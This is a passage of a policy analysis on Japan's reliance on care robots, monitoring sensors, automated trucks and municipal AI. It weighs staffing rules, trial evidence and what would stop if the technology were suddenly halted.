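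The researchers think the simple comparison understates the benefit because homes that struggled to hire were keener to buy robots. Prefectures with generous robot subsidies may also have helped their nursing homes in other ways. The researchers allowed for some of these, including recruitment subsidies, and found that prefectures with and without robot subsidies had similar labour markets, but they could not rule out every difference.

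Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* presents the result more confidently, as a comparison of staffing trends that isolates the effect of robots. The study could not compare trends, because the foundation surveys a different set of homes each year and the researchers could not follow any home over time. The study still provides reasonable evidence that early robots did not cause large job losses. However, its data are nine years old, from a time when most devices did a single task and were not connected to a wider software system. The findings may not apply to a home that has since reorganised its night care around sensors.

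### Restraints, bed sores and falls

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024; later published in *Labour Economics*) is an earlier paper by three of the same economists, but it uses more recent data and does follow homes over time. The three surveyed homes in early 2020 and 2022, asking which devices each home had, which tasks robots did and how residents fared.

Homes with more robots again had more staff, but the difference was much smaller. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the economists report that homes with twice as many monitoring devices had about 3 percent more care staff, or roughly 1.2 people. The average home had 7.7 monitoring devices in 2020, so doubling would mean buying about eight more. Fewer workers left as homes added robots, and most of the extra staff were again on flexible contracts. The study compares homes that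 chose to buy robots with homes that did not, so it cannot show that robots caused these differences. Still, an increase of about one worker is more plausible than a 28 percent increase.

The findings about residents matter more for a halt. As homes added robots, particularly monitoring devices, staff restrained residents less often and fewer residents developed pressure ulcers, which are wounds caused by lying too long in one position. Lee and colleagues also found that care workers shifted their effort towards work that depends on human contact as robots took on more of the other tasks.

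A plausible explanation is that staff feel less need to restrain a resident who might fall if a sensor alerts them as soon as that person gets up. Staff who spend less time on needless room checks also have more time to turn people in bed. If so, a home that lost its sensors could keep every resident fed and washed and still give worse care. Some of the harm might never appear in a count of missed tasks, because a restrained resident is less likely to have a fall that staff would report.

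Mobility aids, however, were associated with more falls. The economists suggest that frail residents can get into difficulty when they use new equipment to move around more. Another possible explanation is that homes where many residents still walk, and so can fall, are more likely to buy mobility aids. If the aids cause falls, removing them would prevent some injuries but might also leave residents sitting for longer.

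### The work that robots add

Surveys of managers can miss much of how workers and machines interact. The anthropologist James Wright did fieldwork for *Robots Won't Save Japan* and found that robots added to caregivers' work.

Some of the extra work seems to come from maintaining the devices and responding to their alerts. Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which staff had to deal with technical faults, maintain the robots and help residents interact with them. In the ministry's interviews, one facility with a sensor in every bed said the system made work more efficient overall, but some residents set off alerts so often that staff had to keep returning to their rooms. It has since bought cameras for some rooms so that staff can check on residents before walking there. Another facility was glad to have intercoms but had to keep paying to repair them, including some that had fallen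 in water.

Wright's finding and the economists' results can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A home where robots create work may need more staff, which would appear as job growth in a survey. A headcount doesn't show whether workers stayed because robots had made the job easier or were hired to deal with the robots. The retention results favour the first explanation, though not conclusively.

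In a survey that the economists ran in January 2020, more than 85 percent of nursing-home managers agreed that lifting aids reduced the physical burden on staff. This can be true even if workers complain that the same machines slow down the morning. The amount of work for staff also depends on the type of device. A bed sensor requires little attention until it sends an alert, while a machine that residents hold, ride or talk to usually needs somebody beside it. Monitoring devices make up most of the equipment in the economists' data, so the results apply less to the machines that people usually picture when they hear "care robot".

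### What humanoid robots could do in 2026

A humanoid robot could in principle work with the same beds, cupboards and corridors as a care worker, so a home would not have to rebuild its rooms. Public demonstrations in 2026 were still far from hands-on care.

At the October trade fair in Tokyo, the Japanese developer Enactic showed a care-assistant robot that is still in development. Financial News reported that the robot folded a T-shirt and zipped it into a tote bag while a company employee operated it by remote control. Enactic is teaching it cleaning and laundry, jobs that do not require care staff.

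Handling cloth and zips is difficult for a robot, so the demonstration was a technical achievement, but it saved no labour because a person controlled every movement. Remote control could still help a short-staffed home if the operator lived in a region with more workers, or if one operator could supervise several robots that mostly ran on their own. In both cases, a person would still be in charge of physically handling frail residents.

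Laundry and cleaning make up much of care assistants' work, so robots that did these jobs without an operator could also free trained staff. A home that lost such robots would fall behind on laundry within days, but it could bring in temporary staff with little training or send the washing to an outside firm. It would find it much harder to replace someone who can safely lift a resident with a broken hip.

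### What would stop if the devices went away today

The evidence suggests that today's devices mostly help workers and seldom replace them. The clearest sign of replacement would be smaller night shifts, but in the ministry's survey only 3.3 percent of providers using monitoring devices had reduced their night staff. Since 47.2 percent of residential services have such devices, that is about 1.6 percent of all residential services. The true share may be lower, because the ministry oversampled providers that claim payments linked to technology.

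Many more had changed how they work at night:

| Change to night rounds | Share of providers using monitoring devices |
|---|---|
| Replaced fixed rounds with visits based on residents' condition | 40.4% |
| Made rounds less often | 35.8% |
| Limited rounds to certain residents or areas | 20.8% |
| Reduced night staff | 3.3% |
| Made no change to rounds | 25.0% |

Providers could choose more than one answer. In a separate question, 77.6 percent said they still made regular rounds for residents who need visits at night, while 20.0 percent visited those residents only when prompted, such as by an alert.

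If the sensors stopped tonight, most homes would have to extend a routine that their staff still practise, and about a fifth of the homes with sensors would have to restart one. Workers would walk more, wake more sleeping residents and find some falls later. They would have less time for other work and might return to restraining residents who try to get up alone. A home that also lost its record software would have to write notes by hand and could lose access to residents' medical histories unless it had kept a copy. Losing the lifting aids would cause more back pain but would stop very little care, since most homes already lift people without them. An AI halt would not affect most hoists and powered braces, because their motors do not need AI.

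The small number of homes that have cut their night staff may understate how much homes rely on sensors. A manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled because sensors make the night shift manageable may not describe that as a staff cut. A home might also rely on sensors to admit frailer residents without adding workers. The ministry did not ask how many workers each home would need without its devices, which would show how much the home depends on them.

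Few homes have staff to spare. *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川 2026), a survey of special nursing homes, found that 64.0 percent were short of staff. That was five percentage points lower than a year earlier, but the average shortage had grown by 1.9 people to 5.5. These homes would probably have to cover the extra rounds through overtime, which few workers can keep up for months.

If most homes lost the devices today, care would get worse and staff would be more tired, but the homes could still run the night shift. The imaginary home with sixty residents and two night workers belongs to the small group that has already cut night staff. Its two workers could not go back to the old routine, which needed four people.

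## How Japan's staffing rules build technology into care

Japan sets a minimum number of staff for every care home that its insurance system pays, but since 2018 the health ministry has let homes count technology such as sensors towards some staffing requirements. A home that cuts staff on this basis has to keep using the sensors, because without them it would have too few workers to comply.

### Fewer workers at night

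The first change was small. Special nursing homes could already earn a bonus for having one more worker on duty at night than the law required. Under the 2018 rule, the health ministry pays the same bonus for 0.9 extra workers if monitoring devices cover at least 15 percent of residents and a committee at the home oversees their use. A home with sixty residents would need nine devices and would save about 36 night shifts a year. If the devices failed, the home would have to fill those shifts again or lose the bonus, but it would still have more staff than the legal minimum.

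In 2021 the health ministry lowered the staffing minimum itself for conventional special nursing homes, which are not divided into small living units. To qualify, a home needs a sensor at every bed, an intercom or similar device for every night worker, and a trial of at least three months. The figures below come from the ministry's *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案* (2023), a draft for the next round of reforms.

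| Residents | Usual minimum at night | Minimum with sensors at every bed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 26–60 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 61–80 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 81–100 | 4 | 3.2 |

The lower figures are averages over the night, so a home with sixty residents must always have one worker present, but the second could leave after 60 percent of the night.

A home can depend on sensors for its daily work long before it needs them to meet the legal staffing minimum. If the imaginary home with sixty residents were a conventional special nursing home, its two night workers would meet the usual minimum even with the sensors switched off, but they would be unable to do the old rounds.

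### The 2024 rule

The 2024 rule covers day and night staff together. It applies to a category of mostly private care homes that provide publicly insured care. These homes normally need one full-time equivalent care worker or nurse for every three residents who need care, but under the rule the health ministry accepts 0.9.

A home must first install a monitoring device in every room, give every care worker an intercom or similar device, and use software that handles records from entry to later use. Residents can ask staff to switch off their monitoring device. The home must also reorganise its work, for instance by assigning cleaning and meal service to care assistants. It then tests the new arrangement for at least three months while still meeting the normal staffing minimum.

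A committee that includes care staff compares the results with those from before the trial. To pass, the home must show that care workers spend a larger share of their time on direct care, that their total hours and overtime have fallen, and that neither residents' wellbeing nor staff stress has worsened. It can then reduce its staffing to the level it reported after the trial, but it must show every year that quality has not declined.

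The ministry's 2023 draft would have allowed any decline in wellbeing that was not "marked". The final rule dropped that qualification, but homes may exclude residents whose scores fell for reasons unrelated to the changes. It is often hard to tell what caused a decline in residents in their eighties and nineties, so the exclusion leaves much to judgement.

The rule also requires some fallback capacity. Homes have to check their devices regularly with the manufacturer, train their staff, and keep making individual visits to residents who need them. Homes must have a list of people who can come in during an emergency, mainly staff who live nearby.

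A home with 90 residents who all need care must have 30 full-time-equivalent staff under the usual rule and 27 under the relaxed one. If it operated with 27 and had to remove its devices permanently, it would no longer qualify for the relaxed minimum and would have to find three more. Any home using the full allowance would, in that situation, need one more full-time worker for every 30 residents.

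Three full-time workers at 40 hours each provide 120 hours a week, which is less than the 168 needed to keep one extra person on duty around the clock. The other 27 could cover the gap by each working about four and a half extra hours a week, or 19 a month. Care workers average 4.6 hours of overtime a month, according to the health ministry's survey from autumn 2025. Staff could probably manage the extra hours for a few weeks, so the emergency list is useful for a short outage. If the technology were withdrawn permanently, homes would have to recruit, and the rule does not require them to have candidates ready.

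### Why few homes use the rule

By the end of November 2025, nine homes, run by three organisations, were using the 2024 rule. By mid-January 2026, local authorities had reported 27 to the health ministry, about 0.4 percent of the roughly 6,400 homes in the category. Even if all 27 had 90 residents and used the full allowance, the rule would have replaced only 81 full-time workers.

When the ministry asked 479 homes why they had not applied, 39.0 percent cited the difficulty of using several technologies together, and 38.2 percent said they were not considering staffing at the lower level. By April 2026, 892 homes in the main part of this category were receiving a separate bonus that requires the same full set of equipment. Yet only a few dozen homes at most seem to have wanted the lower minimum.

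The main reason is probably that most homes already employ many more people than the law requires. The ministry calculated from a 2023 survey that homes covered by the 2024 rule averaged 2.6 residents per worker. Geriatric health facilities, which provide rehabilitation, averaged 2.2, and special nursing homes averaged 2.0. At 2.6 residents per worker, a home with 90 residents has between 34 and 35 full-time equivalents. It could remove every sensor and still have more than the 30 that the usual rule requires, so the 2024 rule makes no difference to it.

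An average can hide homes that are close to the limit, and the ministry's figures do not show how many there are. One of them is Charm Suite Ryokuchi Koen in Osaka, which took part in a health ministry trial in 2025. According to the trial report, the home had close to three residents per worker because it could not recruit. It filled gaps with people hired for single shifts, who sometimes cancelled on the day or arrived late. Its managers hoped the relaxed rule would let them run every shift with their own staff. The minimum constrains a home like this, so if it lost the devices, it would have to look for more workers in a labour market that had already failed to supply enough.

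Other early users seem to be doing better. Eight homes using the relaxed rule reported an average of 1.3 hours of overtime a month for fiscal 2024, compared with 4.8 hours in homes that received only the basic technology bonus. Eight homes are too few to show that the rule reduced overtime, and well-run homes may have been the first to apply.

Even with high average staffing, homes can become more dependent on technology. A 90-resident home with average staffing could cut four or five full-time equivalent staff and still meet the usual minimum. It would not need to run a trial, prove that quality had not fallen or draw up an emergency list. If sensors made those cuts possible, the home would depend on the sensors without any of the safeguards in the 2024 rule.

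### What the 33.2 percent target means

The government expects staffing to change much more than the 2024 rule alone allows. In its June 2025 plan for labour-saving investment, it set targets for more flexible staffing in special nursing homes, geriatric health facilities and the homes covered by the 2024 rule. The targets are 1.3 percent by 2026, 8.1 percent by 2029 and 33.2 percent by 2040.

The health ministry defines the indicator behind the 33.2 percent target as the rate of change in staffing since its 2023 survey, not the share of homes using relaxed staffing. It does not give a formula, so the target could mean 33.2 percent more residents per worker or 33.2 percent fewer workers per resident.

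| Type of home | Residents per worker in 2023 | With 33.2% more residents per worker | With 33.2% fewer workers per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special nursing homes | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Geriatric health facilities | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Homes covered by the 2024 rule | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

The first interpretation seems more likely. In the same plan, the government expects the most advanced homes to cut total working time by 25 percent, which would let each worker look after a third more residents.

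Under both interpretations, the last row has more residents per worker than the 3.33 allowed by the 2024 rule. If all three types of home changed at the same rate, the government would have to lower the minimum staffing level again. Staffing at an average home with 90 residents would fall from between 34 and 35 full-time equivalents to 26 under the first interpretation, or 23 under the second. If technology made that reduction possible, losing the technology could leave the home about 9 to 12 workers short, compared with three in the earlier example.

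The ministry's minimum goal for 2040, a 20 percent cut in working time, would let each worker look after only 25 percent more residents, which is less than the staffing target requires under the first interpretation. The ministry also wants homes to use the time they save for direct care, training and shorter hours. An hour spent talking to residents cannot also be cut from the rota, so meeting both aims would require saving considerably more than 20 percent of working time.

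Japan's government hopes that robots will do some of the care work. Its roadmap sets a target of 700,000 AI robots in care by 2040, starting with record-keeping, serving meals and cleaning rooms. Nothing yet shows that care homes can reach that target.

### What the ministry's trials found

The best available evidence comes from ten facilities that the ministry studied in fiscal 2024. Nine belonged to the category covered by the new rule and one was a special nursing home. The facilities combined sensors, intercoms and record software with a new division of work. For five days, workers recorded how they spent their time, and the ministry converted the results to an eight-hour shift.

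| Facilities | Average residents per worker | Minutes of direct care per shift | Workers in the time study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three homes continuing from the previous year | 2.80 → 2.98 | 209.3 → 232.3 | 77, then 60 |
| Six homes new to the trial | 2.66 → 2.91 | 233.8 → 251.1 | 91, then 87 |
| One special nursing home | 2.7 → 3.0 | 257.7 → 277.3 | 17, then 14 |

The number of residents per worker rose in nine of the ten facilities and fell slightly in the other. The largest change was from 2.60 to 3.14. Four homes ended with more than three residents per worker, which only the relaxed rule would allow, but none reached 3.33. The average across all ten rose by almost 9 percent, slightly more than the increase the government wants nationally by 2029. These homes were keen and received outside support, so others may find it harder to achieve similar increases.

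The trials had no comparison group to separate the effect of the equipment from other changes. At the special nursing home, for example, some staff had resigned or gone on leave by the final measurements, so its ratio would have risen even without new equipment. Its managers reported that the standard of care had stayed the same and that overtime had not increased much, despite an outbreak of influenza. This is encouraging evidence that devices can help a home through a staff shortage, but it comes from a single facility.

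The extra time for direct care also came partly from time that staff had kept free. In the three continuing homes, direct care rose by 23.0 minutes per shift, while time available for sudden needs fell from 36.6 to 22.9 minutes, a drop equal to more than half of the increase. Residents may well have benefited, since staff noticed many of them smiling more often. But a home with less spare time is less able to cope if its sensors fail.

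The ministry's way of counting time could also raise the recorded share of work spent on direct care without residents receiving more of it. In each trial, some workers left their usual duties to act as "supporters" and took over chores such as laundry. The ministry counted any direct care they gave but excluded the rest of their work. Suppose ten workers spend half of their 80 hours on direct care. If two become supporters and do 16 hours of chores, the other eight can still provide all 40 hours of direct care. The recorded share rises from 50 to 62.5 percent because the total falls to 64 hours.

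In a larger trial in 12 homes in 2025–26, the health ministry's researchers found that direct care rose from 227.0 to 252.3 minutes per shift. Miscellaneous indirect work fell by 30.4 minutes, more than enough to account for the increase. Time spent on rounds and walking fell by only 2.1 minutes, while time spent preparing and checking devices rose by 3.0 minutes.

Reorganising chores therefore seems to have mattered much more than adding sensors, although some homes already had sensors before the trial. If so, halting AI would undo only a small part of the improvement, because an assistant can make beds without software. The researchers also left supporters out of the staffing ratio but allowed them to step in when several residents called at once, so the trial tested lower staffing with extra people still in the building.

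Residents' wellbeing also declined in the 2025–26 trial. Staff rated the 548 residents on a standard wellbeing scale, the same one homes use to prove quality under the 2024 rule. The share in the highest band fell from 31 to 20 percent, and the share in the lowest band rose from 5 to 11 percent. More than half of the residents were over 90, so ageing or illness could explain the fall. But the trial had no comparison group of similar homes that kept their old routines, so the researchers cannot rule out that the changes made residents feel worse.

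### How payments speed up adoption

For most homes, payments probably matter more than the legal minimum. In 2024 the ministry introduced a monthly technology bonus for each resident, worth 10 points (about 100 yen) at the basic level and 100 points (about 1,000 yen) at the higher one. Homes need at least one type of device for the basic bonus, and the full set plus evidence of results for the higher one. By April 2026, 50.3 percent of special nursing homes were claiming the basic bonus and 4.3 percent the higher one.

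Cost helps explain the difference. A home with 90 residents would receive about 1.1 million yen a year at the higher level. Sensors for every room would cost about 23 million yen at the average price, so the bonus would take 21 years to cover them. With the four-fifths subsidy, it would take a little over four years, not counting intercoms or software. Among homes on the basic bonus, 61.6 percent told the ministry they had not moved up because it was hard to provide monitoring for every resident.

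A much larger incentive greatly increased the use of Japan's care-plan data system. Care managers, who plan services for people living at home, exchange schedules and records with service providers every month. Many used to do this by fax or post and then retype the figures. The online system, which opened in fiscal 2023, lets their software exchange the data directly.

In May 2025, 5.3 percent of eligible providers had a licence. The operator then waived the fee, but by November the share had risen only to 9.3 percent. In December the ministry announced support for higher wages and better working conditions, and made membership of the system one of the requirements for receiving it. The share reached 27.0 percent in March 2026 and 53.1 percent in July. Under the fee changes that took effect in June, providers also have to show they have exchanged data.

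Linking the system to money for wages therefore seems to have achieved much more than making it free, since employers struggling to keep staff can hardly turn down money for their pay. The two measures overlapped, and word of mouth may also have helped, but the timing strongly suggests that the payments made the difference.

An office can hold a licence without relying on the system. In an early trial, nine care-management offices used it for only about 40 percent of their plans on average, yet the time they spent checking, entering and exchanging data fell from 15.6 to 9.1 hours a month. If the system shut down, each office would have to go back to paper and spend about six and a half more hours a month on this work, which would be inconvenient but manageable.

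The system is a data exchange that does not need AI, but it shows how quickly a government can make a technology normal across a sector. Nursing homes might install sensors just as quickly if the ministry linked wages to installing them. A fault in a widely used product could then affect many more homes within a year, before managers had decided which old routines to keep.

### What could change in 2027

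The health ministry is due to revise care fees and staffing rules again in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. In a committee paper of August 28, 2026, it asked how to encourage further use of technology, what to do about night-time monitoring in particular, and how to reward advanced homes as well as home-visit and day services. It did not propose a new staffing minimum.

The ministry highlighted a trial in which night monitoring cut the combined time for direct care, rounds and walking by about 100 minutes per worker in special nursing homes. That figure comes from two homes and about 13 workers. Across 141 facilities studied since fiscal 2020, many of which had sensors for only some residents, the average saving was 23 minutes. The 100-minute figure would be a weak basis for lowering night staffing nationwide.

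The ministry counts a reduction in direct care at night as a saving, because staff no longer wake people unnecessarily, but under the 2024 rule a home must show that the share of direct care has risen. In February 2026 the government's Council for Regulatory Reform argued that this requirement could discourage homes from using machines that wash residents or turn them in bed, since these reduce direct care. It asked the ministry to test such machines, decide by the end of fiscal 2029 whether to change the requirement, and make any changes by the first half of fiscal 2030. A decision on simplifying the paperwork for the existing rule is due sooner, in fiscal 2026.

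Relaxed staffing could also spread to other types of home before the next revision. In 2023 the ministry's advisers recommended extending it without waiting for a revision if trials succeeded at several providers and a careful review supported the change. Special nursing homes would be the most important addition, but they average one worker for every two residents, which is even further above the minimum staffing level.

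If homes were allowed to cut staff because machines provided hands-on care, they would depend on those machines in a different way than they depend on sensors. When a bed sensor fails, workers can look into the room or put a bell at the foot of the bed to hear when a resident gets up, as one home in the ministry's trials used to do. If a machine that turns residents at night fails, workers have to turn each resident by hand every few hours, and a home that has cut staff because of the machine may not have enough people to do it.

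## Freight and local government with fewer workers

Hauliers and municipal offices, like care homes, are short of workers, but much of their work can wait a day or move somewhere else. A care home that loses its monitoring devices needs extra staff that same night. Japan's freight industry has also already experienced something close to a sudden loss of labour, because in 2024 the country cut the hours that truck drivers may work.

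### The overtime cap

Since April 2024, Japanese truck drivers have been limited to 960 hours of overtime a year, or about 80 a month. Hiyama (2024) reported in *New rules drive struggling trucking sector to the edge* that there was no effective limit before then, and many drivers worked almost around the clock to supplement low pay. Separate rules cut the maximum time a driver can be on duty each year, including breaks, from 3,516 hours to 3,400.

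Officials expected that, without countermeasures, trucks would be able to carry 14 percent less freight than the country needed in 2024 and 34 percent less in 2030, shortfalls of about 400 million and 900 million tonnes. These forecasts appear in a briefing by the White Logistics Movement (2023), a campaign to improve working conditions in the industry.

Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, concluded in *総合物流施策大綱（2026年度～2030年度）* (2026), its logistics plan for the rest of the decade, that the country had largely overcome the 2024 gap and avoided major disruption. MLIT credits fuller trucks, fewer repeat deliveries and other joint efforts by government and industry. But freight carried by commercial trucks also fell from 2.84 billion tonnes in 2019 to 2.51 billion in 2024, a drop of 330 million tonnes, which is more than four-fifths of the gap that officials had feared. Some of that drop may itself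 be a result of the shortage, because the figures leave out freight that no truck was available to carry.

The Japan Institute of Logistics Systems' *物流2024年問題の影響と現状に係る実態調査* (2026), a survey of 299 respondents, most of them from large companies, supports this suspicion. In the survey, 58.5 percent could still ship goods as before, but 61.2 percent of the logistics firms had turned down jobs during the year for lack of trucks or staff. Among the companies sending goods, nearly 70 percent had at some point accepted slower or less frequent deliveries, and about three-quarters were also paying more for transport. Japan coped with the cap by raising prices, waiting longer and sending less, and hardly any of that required AI.

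MLIT has since replaced the 34 percent forecast. In its *2030年度に想定される輸送力不足への対応方針*, the fiscal 2030 shortage depends on how much freight there is and how quickly drivers' hours fall.

| Case for fiscal 2030, if nothing is done | Freight to carry | Capacity | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight shrinks slightly, recent trends in drivers and hours continue | 2.43 billion tonnes | 2.26 billion tonnes | 7% |
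| Freight stays at its 2024 level, drivers and hours fall faster | 2.51 billion tonnes | 2.13 billion tonnes | 15% |
| Freight returns to its 2019 level, drivers and hours fall faster | 2.84 billion tonnes | 2.13 billion tonnes | 25% |

MLIT expects its planned measures to add 25.7 percentage points of capacity, just enough to cover the worst-case shortage of 25 percent. That margin is doubtful, because the shortage is a share of 2019's freight volume, while the gains appear to be shares of 2024's smaller volume. If so, the measures would add about 645 million tonnes against a shortage of 720 million. More than half of the gain would come from shorter waits at loading bays and fuller trucks, and only a small part from driverless trucks. A driver now spends about 750 hours a year waiting, loading and unloading, and the average truck runs at 41 percent of its capacity, counting empty return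 trips.

### Driverless trucks that still have drivers

Engineers grade automated driving by who is responsible for watching the road. At Level 2 the truck steers and brakes, but a driver supervises it throughout and takes the wheel when necessary. At Level 4 the truck drives itself under set conditions, such as on one stretch of motorway, and must stop safely on its own if something fails.

Japan's main test road is the Shin-Tomei Expressway, part of the route between Tokyo and Osaka. Since March 2025, a lane along about 100 kilometres of it in Shizuoka Prefecture has given automated vehicles priority late at night. In February 2026 the software company TIER IV, the delivery firm Yamato Transport and the truck maker Mitsubishi Fuso sent a semi-trailer with customers' parcels on two round trips between Tokyo and Osaka. EVMagz reported that the truck drove hands-free for about 100 of the 500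 kilometres each way, with a driver in the cab to intervene. The truck maker Isuzu and its American partner, Applied Intuition, have announced daily 450-kilometre runs with commercial cargo between Tochigi and Aichi prefectures.

The start-up T2 has gone furthest towards a regular service. Its trucks carry plastic resin for the chemical company Toray, driving themselves for about 440 kilometres of a 520-kilometre route while a driver supervises, according to ChemXplore's *Toray and T2 commercialize autonomous petrochemical trucking*. By June 2026 T2 had 17 commercial customers. In March one of its trucks covered roughly 500 kilometres of motorway between the Tokyo and Osaka regions without the driver touching the steering, according to a company release carried by Washinmura, *T2 Achieves Japan's First Automated Toll Gate Passage by Autonomous Truck* (2026). T2 aims to start a Level 4 service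 in fiscal 2027.

If Japan switched off all this software tomorrow, the drivers would take the wheel and have a more tiring night, but the resin would still arrive. A Level 2 truck needs as many drivers as an ordinary one, so a halt would not increase the number of drivers needed.

A fault in a Level 4 truck would be harder to deal with because there may be nobody on board. MLIT wants one person to monitor several trucks remotely. That person could see that a truck had stopped and send help, but somebody might still have to travel to the motorway and drive it away. Operators could manage this for a single breakdown, but if a regulator ordered every truck of one type to stop at two in the morning, they would need a driver for each truck at once, across hundreds of kilometres of road. Ordering the trucks to finish their journeys and then stay at the depot would avoid most of that problem, provided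 the fault was not too dangerous for them to keep driving for a few hours.

Level 4 trucks already operate commercially in the United States and China, according to MLIT. Both countries have much younger populations than Japan, so ageing evidently doesn't determine which countries adopt driverless trucks first. It does affect how easily a country could find drivers again, and in that respect the United States would be better placed than Japan to withdraw its driverless trucks.

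### What would stop in 2030, and in 2040

MLIT's target is 1,000 automated trucks by fiscal 2030. It has set a combined goal for freight carried by rail, ship, aircraft, double-length trucks and automated trucks, and separate goals for all but the automated trucks. Subtracting the separate goals from the combined one leaves about 3 billion tonne-kilometres for the automated trucks (one tonne-kilometre is one tonne carried one kilometre). With ten-tonne loads, each truck would have to cover nearly 300,000 kilometres a year, or more than 800 a day.

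No single driver could do that, because the average driver of a large truck works 2,484 hours a year and spends 750 of them waiting and loading. The remaining 1,730 or so hours are enough to drive about 139,000 kilometres at 80 kilometres an hour. Replacing the 1,000 trucks would therefore take roughly 2,000 drivers. Japan has about 1.2 million drivers of trucks, buses and taxis, based on a calculation in MLIT's plan, so a halt in 2030 would leave it short of less than 0.2 percent of that number. Hauliers and their customers could probably manage with slower deliveries and fewer shipments, as they did in 2024.

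The same calculation gives a much larger figure for 2050, when Japan would have about 200,000 fewer commercial drivers if their number fell in line with the population. MLIT uses this figure to argue for investment, since a sector that maintained its present volume through automation would save a trillion yen a year in wages. The figure also allows a rough estimate of dependence on automation. If the decline were steady, Japan would have lost about 120,000 of those drivers by 2040, a tenth of today's total. If automated vehicles had taken over all their work, a halt would leave that tenth of the work undone.

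A tenth is close to the shortage that officials predicted for 2024, but Japan had more than five years' warning of the overtime cap, and a safety halt might come overnight. The estimate could be too high, because freight may keep shrinking with the population and leave less work to cover. It could also be too low. MLIT expects the working-age population to fall by 24 percent between 2025 and 2050, faster than the population as a whole, and only 10 percent of people in road haulage are under 30, compared with 17 percent across all industries.

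Hauliers have also started recruiting abroad. Japan will admit up to 22,100 foreign drivers of trucks, buses and taxis by March 2029 under its main skilled-worker visa. Yamato's parent company plans to hire up to 500 Vietnamese drivers over five years from 2027, and the logistics group SBS wants foreign nationals to make up about 30 percent of its drivers within ten years, according to The Star's *Japan relies on foreign workers to secure its transportation capacity* (2026). Hauliers could put these trained drivers back on the motorway if driverless trucks were paused, a reserve they would lack if they had bought driverless trucks and stopped recruiting.

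How easily freight could return to human drivers depends largely on how much of the journey is automated. T2's *Social Issues* describes a service between hubs in which trucks drive themselves on the motorway and people drive the first and last stretches. The industry would then keep many people who can handle a large truck, though they would be used to short daytime trips and there might be too few for the long ones. Under a more radical plan, the government hopes to open the first section of a separate road space in the mid-2030s, where unmanned carriers would move freight automatically. If those carriers have no cab, drivers couldn't take them over, and the goods would have to go back onto ordinary trucks.

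### Warehouses and ports

Automation is more common inside warehouses. In fiscal 2025, 12 percent of warehouse operators were automating indoor work, for example with driverless carts, and MLIT wants 20 percent by 2030. A warehouse is more like a factory than a motorway is, because its owner controls the floor, the shelves and who walks between them.

Many warehouse machines don't need AI. A cart that follows a strip on the floor or a crane that fetches a numbered box can run on fixed rules and would keep working if AI were halted. Where AI plans the picking or recognises the goods, staff could often go back to walking the aisles with a list. They couldn't do this where the racks are too high and too close together for people, so how much a warehouse could do by hand depends largely on its design.

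Ordinary software can be more of a bottleneck than AI. In July 2023 a cyberattack on the computer system at the port of Nagoya stopped work at every container terminal there. The cranes and workers were still there, but the workers had no way to know which container went where. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) found that none of the country's ports held a drill for a system failure or cyberattack that fiscal year. It now wants all of them to hold one every year. If AI takes over scheduling in ports and warehouses, losing it could stop work in the same way.

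### What municipal offices use AI for

Japan's local governments issue certificates, collect taxes, allocate nursery places and pay many benefits. In 2018 a study group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, looking ahead to 2040, argued that municipalities should be ready to do their essential work with half the usual staff. This was a planning goal, not a forecast of staff numbers, but it has shaped policy since. In 2025 the ministry's working group on AI in local government again gave staff shortages as a main reason to use AI.

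Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications surveys all 1,788 local governments every year. Its companion survey on generative AI, *自治体における生成AI導入状況* (2026), found that every prefecture and large designated city had adopted the technology by October 2025, compared with only 45.6 percent of other municipalities. The ministry's *自治体におけるAI・RPA活用促進（令和７年度）* (2026) found that 62 percent of those other municipalities used older kinds of AI, such as speech recognition.

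The smallest offices, where losing a clerk does the most harm, are the slowest to adopt AI. When the ministry asked about obstacles to adopting older kinds of AI, the most common answer was a lack of people to work on it. Nguyen found a similar pattern among firms, where size mattered more for adoption than the age of the population. A staff shortage gives an office a reason to automate but also leaves fewer people to set up the system.

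Local governments use generative AI mostly to draft text. The most common use is writing speeches and greetings for officials, followed by summaries of meetings, answers to expected questions in the local assembly, and emails. Drafting replies to residents' questions ranks sixth. If these tools disappeared, staff would write the texts themselves, shorten them, or do without some of them. One city of 51,000 people reported that AI had cut the time it spent on such writing from 190 hours a month to 51. Without AI, it would need another 139 hours of staff time a month, which is less than one full-time job.

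Older AI saves more time in some offices. The examples below are among the most striking the ministry chose to publish, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. Some of the hours are estimates for the rest of the year.

| Municipality | What the AI does | Hours saved a year | What would happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komae | Phones residents about undeclared or unpaid tax | 12,700 | Far fewer calls |
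| Nagayo | Transcribes meetings | 5,770 | Later or shorter minutes |
| Nerima | Helps staff decide how to pursue tax arrears | 2,475 | Slower investigations |
| Itami | Answers residents' questions online | 1,930 | More calls and visits to the office |
| Iwaki | Matches children to nursery places | 680 | Extra work just before the school year |

Hours saved are a poor measure of dependence. The 12,700 hours saved in Komae equal the work of six or seven people, but the system also phones residents whom staff never had time to call. Without it, the office would drop many of those calls and lose some tax revenue, but it wouldn't need six new clerks.

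Some of the largest savings would continue even if AI were halted completely. Ehime Prefecture saves about 26,000 hours a year with software that repeats fixed steps on a computer, such as copying permit details into a register. The software follows a script and does not learn, so there would be no reason to include it in an order aimed at AI.

### Decisions about residents

No system on the ministry's list decides by itself who receives a benefit. The systems in Iwaki and Nerima come closest. Nursery matching requires weighing every family's circumstances and preferences against the places available, and Iwaki reports that AI has cut this work by 80 percent. Without AI, the city would need another 680 hours of work, which ten people could do in under two weeks if they still knew the rules. But the work comes all at once, and parents about to return to their jobs can't wait until summer for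 an answer.

In Nerima's trial, AI cut the time needed to judge whether a taxpayer's assets should be investigated from 30 minutes to three. If an office came to rely on the AI and then lost it, the same staff could make these judgments at only a tenth of the pace. They could still start with the largest debts, and most tax debts would still be owed a month later.

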